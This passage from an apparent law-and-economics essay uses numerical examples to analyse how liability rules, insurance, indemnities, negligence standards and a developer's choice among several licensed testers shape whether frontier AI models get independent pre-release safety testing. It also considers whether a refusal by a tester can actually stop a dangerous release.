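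Lower damages would work more easily. The developer will accept at most $3 million of added cost, so the evaluator could bear up to 30% of the harm. In Partnoy's example, a gatekeeper agrees to bear 10%. Here that would add $1 million to the fee, and the developer would still buy the test. But Partnoy bases the gatekeeper's share on the cash the client actually pays in a settlement or judgment. An evaluator would therefore owe nothing if the developer escaped liability, and little if the developer went bankrupt before paying much.

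The evaluator could also ask the developer to reimburse any damages. Partnoy reports that companies issuing securities generally give their investment banks this promise, called an indemnity, which is partly why the banks rarely pay damages for securities fraud. An indemnity would bring the evaluator's fee back down to $2 million, but it would remove most of the evaluator's financial reason to be careful. The developer would bear the expected $10 million itself, so it would still drop the test unless it was already liable for the harm.

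If the developer already had to pay for all the harm its model caused, the test would save it $40 million in expected damages, on top of the original $5 million benefit, so it would be willing to pay $12 million for the test. (This leaves aside Ramakrishnan's worry that test records can help victims sue.) Evaluator liability is therefore least likely to discourage testing when the developer is liable and able to pay, which is also when a gatekeeper is least needed.

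Even full liability may not persuade a developer to buy the test when the potential harm is catastrophic. If the harm were $100 billion and the developer had $5 billion in assets, the test would reduce the developer's expected liability by 4% of $5 billion, or $200 million. An evaluator liable for the whole harm would have to charge just over $1 billion. In practice, the evaluator could not buy insurance for the full $100 billion at any price.

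The fee rises this far only if the evaluator can pay the damages. An uninsured evaluator with $20 million in assets has an expected loss of $200,000 and can charge $2.2 million. The developer keeps buying the test, but most victims go uncompensated. A legislature could require evaluators to carry insurance, but it would have to specify whom the insurance protects. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. Langenbucher thinks this insurance more likely covers claims by the companies they certify than claims by injured people.

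### When the developer doesn't want to fix the problem

So far the developer has fixed every danger that the evaluator found. But it may prefer to release the model as it is. Say that the release would bring in $50 million and the evaluator refuses to approve it. The refusal stops the release only if

cost of the cheapest way round the evaluator > gain from releasing.

If the developer can publish its own test results instead, and loses only $1 million because some customers are less impressed, it releases the model and comes out $49 million ahead. If releasing the model without approval would lead a court to suspend it for months, at a cost of $500 million, the developer does not release it.

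A legislature that blocks most ways of bypassing the evaluator may achieve nothing if it leaves a cheap one open. Suppose a law imposes the $500 million delay on developers that skip testing but accepts an in-house test that costs $1 million. The developer would choose the in-house test and avoid the delay. The penalty also deters the developer only if it expects the government to enforce it. If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance of the $500 million delay, the expected cost is $25 million and it skips testing. In this example, the chance of enforcement has to exceed 10%.

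Damages can make the evaluator search harder and refuse more often, but they don't make its refusal more expensive to ignore, so the evaluator's liability does not appear in the inequality. Suppose liability raises the share of dangerous models that an evaluator refuses from 60% to 80%. If the cheapest way to bypass the evaluator costs $1 million, developers release all the dangerous models, as before. If it costs $500 million, the evaluator stops 80 of every 100 dangerous releases instead of 60. If each release would cause $1 billion of harm, that prevents another $20 billion of harm.

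If a refusal is binding, a developer that could fix the danger for $10 million would make the repair and go ahead with the project, because it would still have $40 million left from the release. If the refusal is not binding, the developer would instead pay $1 million to bypass the evaluator and save $9 million. Voluntary evaluators can therefore still bring about repairs that cost less than a bypass, and more expensive ones that the developer wants for its own reasons. The law makes the most difference to repairs that cost more than a bypass but less than the release is worth.

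Pressure from customers or investors can make bypassing an evaluator more expensive, but it mainly deters developers with little to gain from a release. If ignoring a bad report would cost $100 million in lost sales, a developer expecting $50 million from the release would hold back, while one expecting $400 million would proceed.

Once approval is compulsory, Hamdani's problem with fees applies again in its original form. A developer whose perfectly safe model would earn $8 million cannot pay a $12 million fee, so the public loses a useful product. The fee matters little to the largest developers, some of whose models might earn $12 million in a few days. The problem is a better reason to exempt small developers from the mandate, or to subsidize their tests, than to abandon the mandate.

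### Three testers and one required approval

A legal mandate may still leave the developer free to choose its tester. Imagine that a release needs approval from any one of three licensed testers, and that each refuses a dangerous model with probability 0.8. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, or about 49%.

With a single assigned tester, the chance would be 20%. Each tester is as good as before, but the developer has three chances to benefit from a mistake.

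For a release worth $50 million, each attempt is worth 20% of that, or $10 million. A developer that knows its model is dangerous will keep trying if the fee is $2 million, but won't try at all if strict liability raises the fee to $12 million. Here the higher fee deters a wrongdoer because the developer can't release the model without paying an evaluator. If the release were worth $100 million, however, each attempt would be worth $20 million and the developer would pay the $12 million fee.

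Liability can also make the testers more careful. If all three refuse 90% of dangerous models, the chance that at least one approves falls to about 27%. But every tester has to improve. If two refuse 90% and the third refuses only half, the developer's chance of approval is about 60%, higher than when all three refused 80%. Competition could also lower refusal rates if testers tend to lose the developers they refuse, as New York's vehicle inspectors tended to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

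In *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Tuch criticizes earlier writers for assuming that a transaction has one gatekeeper, or several who could each stop a fraud alone. In practice, lawyers, banks and accountants depend on one another to deter fraud, and Tuch proposes reforms to compel them to cooperate. The three rival testers also depend on one another, because the first tester's refusal achieves nothing if the second approves.

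A duty to disclose earlier refusals would let the second tester learn from the first. Of every 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the first tester refuses 40 of them. If testers also mistakenly refuse 10% of safe models, the first tester refuses 95 of the 950 safe ones. A refused model therefore has a 40 in 135 chance of being dangerous, or about 30%, compared with 5% for a new model.

A strictly liable tester would have good reason to use this information. If it ran only the usual test on a model that another tester had refused, its expected damages would be about $59 million, more than the release is worth to the developer, so it would do better to test more thoroughly. If that raised the second and third testers' refusal rate to 95%, a dangerous model's chance of getting approved somewhere would fall from 49% to 28%. A tester that loses nothing by approving a dangerous model might read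 the disclosure and run the usual test anyway, so the disclosure duty works better alongside liability or active supervision. The duty also needs a penalty for concealment and should cover tests that a developer ended early.

Disclosure also reduces Hamdani's adverse selection, because the testers can now charge riskier clients more. It does not eliminate adverse selection, since about 70% of the models that the first tester refused are safe, so their developers have a legitimate reason to seek a second opinion. With three testers and no disclosure, all three would refuse only 0.1% of safe models. If disclosure made the later testers refuse 20% of safe models instead of 10%, that figure would rise to 0.4%, which seems acceptable given how many additional dangerous models would be stopped.

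*Market Lessons for Gatekeepers* (Choi 1998) makes a related proposal that, when buyers don't know which certifiers are good, lawmakers should publish information about the certifiers' past performance so that poor ones have to charge less. Frontier AI catastrophes would be too rare to reveal a poor tester, but a record of who approved models that others had refused would at least help a regulator decide which approvals to check.

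The 49% figure also depends on the testers making independent mistakes. They may not, because they share methods and often hire from the same companies. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, a second or third attempt would never help, and the developer's chance of finding an approval would be 20%. More realistically, they would share only some mistakes. If all three testers miss the same 10% of dangerous models and make independent mistakes on the rest, each can still refuse 80% of dangerous models overall, and the developer's chance is about 37%.

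When testers make the same mistakes, developers therefore gain less from shopping around. The public also gains less from second opinions, as the table shows for a law that required all three testers to approve.

| Rule | Independent mistakes | Shared 10% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One assigned tester | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of three may approve | 49% | 37% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 10% |

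The figures show a dangerous model's chances of release when earlier refusals are not disclosed. Requiring all three approvals would stop almost every dangerous model if the evaluators' mistakes were independent, but the blind spot makes a dangerous model more than ten times as likely to be released. The requirement would also stop about 27% of safe models if false alarms were independent. A legislature that wanted several approvals should therefore look for testers with different methods, not just more testers.

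### Negligence, and testing without a fee

If the law used a negligence rule and reasonable care cost $2 million, the fee in the voluntary example would stay at $2 million and the developer would keep testing. But courts can make mistakes, especially in a field with few settled standards. If a court would wrongly find a careful evaluator negligent in 20% of cases, the expected damages would be $2 million and the fee would be $4 million, still low enough for the developer to keep testing. If the error rate were above 30%, the developer would drop the test, as it did under strict liability.

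Langenbucher notes that Hamdani treats negligence as the best rule if regulators are perfectly informed, a condition that is hard to meet here. An imperfect standard can also encourage the wrong kind of care. One of the known flaws of gatekeeper liability, according to Tuch, is that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. An evaluator might spend extra money on documenting an ordinary test instead of designing a better one.

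A negligence standard doesn't solve the problem of developers choosing among testers. If a court accepts an 80% detection rate as reasonable, a developer can still take a dangerous model to all three testers and have a 49% chance that at least one approves it, and none of the testers would owe damages.

When a nonprofit tests for free, its donors bear the cost of liability, so developers face no higher fee that would drive them away. With a budget of $24 million a year, the nonprofit can run 12 tests at $2 million each. If the law makes it strictly liable and it has to buy full insurance for another $10 million per test, it can run only two. The other ten tests would lack funding, even though developers would accept them. Without insurance, the nonprofit might keep working and risk bankruptcy, or it might decline to test the most dangerous models.

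Economic models of online platforms suggest that pricing also affects the choice of liability rule. Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Safety*, find that when consumers pay a positive price, strict liability and negligence both lead platforms to take efficient precautions. Spier and Van Loo call a platform's pricing structure a key factor in which rule gives better incentives. The comparison with evaluators is loose, since consumers in Hua and Spier's model are both customers and possible victims, but it is a reason not to assume that a rule designed for paid auditors would suit METR.

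Choi offers an alternative that fits voluntary evaluators better. Certifiers would choose their own screening procedures and level of accuracy and submit them to the government. They could also choose to face penalties for breaking these commitments. A careful evaluator could, for example, promise a set number of days of testing with the safeguards off, without insuring against every danger it might miss. Choi says this works where contracts link all the relevant parties. But the victims of an AI-assisted epidemic would have no contract with anyone involved, so evaluators and developers might settle on procedures too weak to protect them.

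The conclusion that liability reduces voluntary testing is therefore fairly fragile. It holds under strict liability when the evaluator is insured or rich enough to pay and the developer would not otherwise bear much of the harm. A negligence rule with reliable courts, or a low enough cap on damages, can prevent the reduction. The danger of letting developers choose among testers is more robust, though its size depends on how much the testers' mistakes overlap and whether testers learn of earlier refusals. The bypass condition applies whatever the liability rule, fee or tester, because changing these does not increase what a developer loses by ignoring a refusal.

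Spier and Van Loo argue that the chilling effects of liability should influence the level of damages and the choice between fault-based and strict liability, but should not rule out liability altogether. For a voluntary evaluator, this favors a narrow rule, such as one imposing damages only for knowingly misreporting its tests. An honest evaluator would then expect to pay almost nothing beyond occasional legal defense costs. Its fee would barely change, and the developer in the first example would still buy the test.
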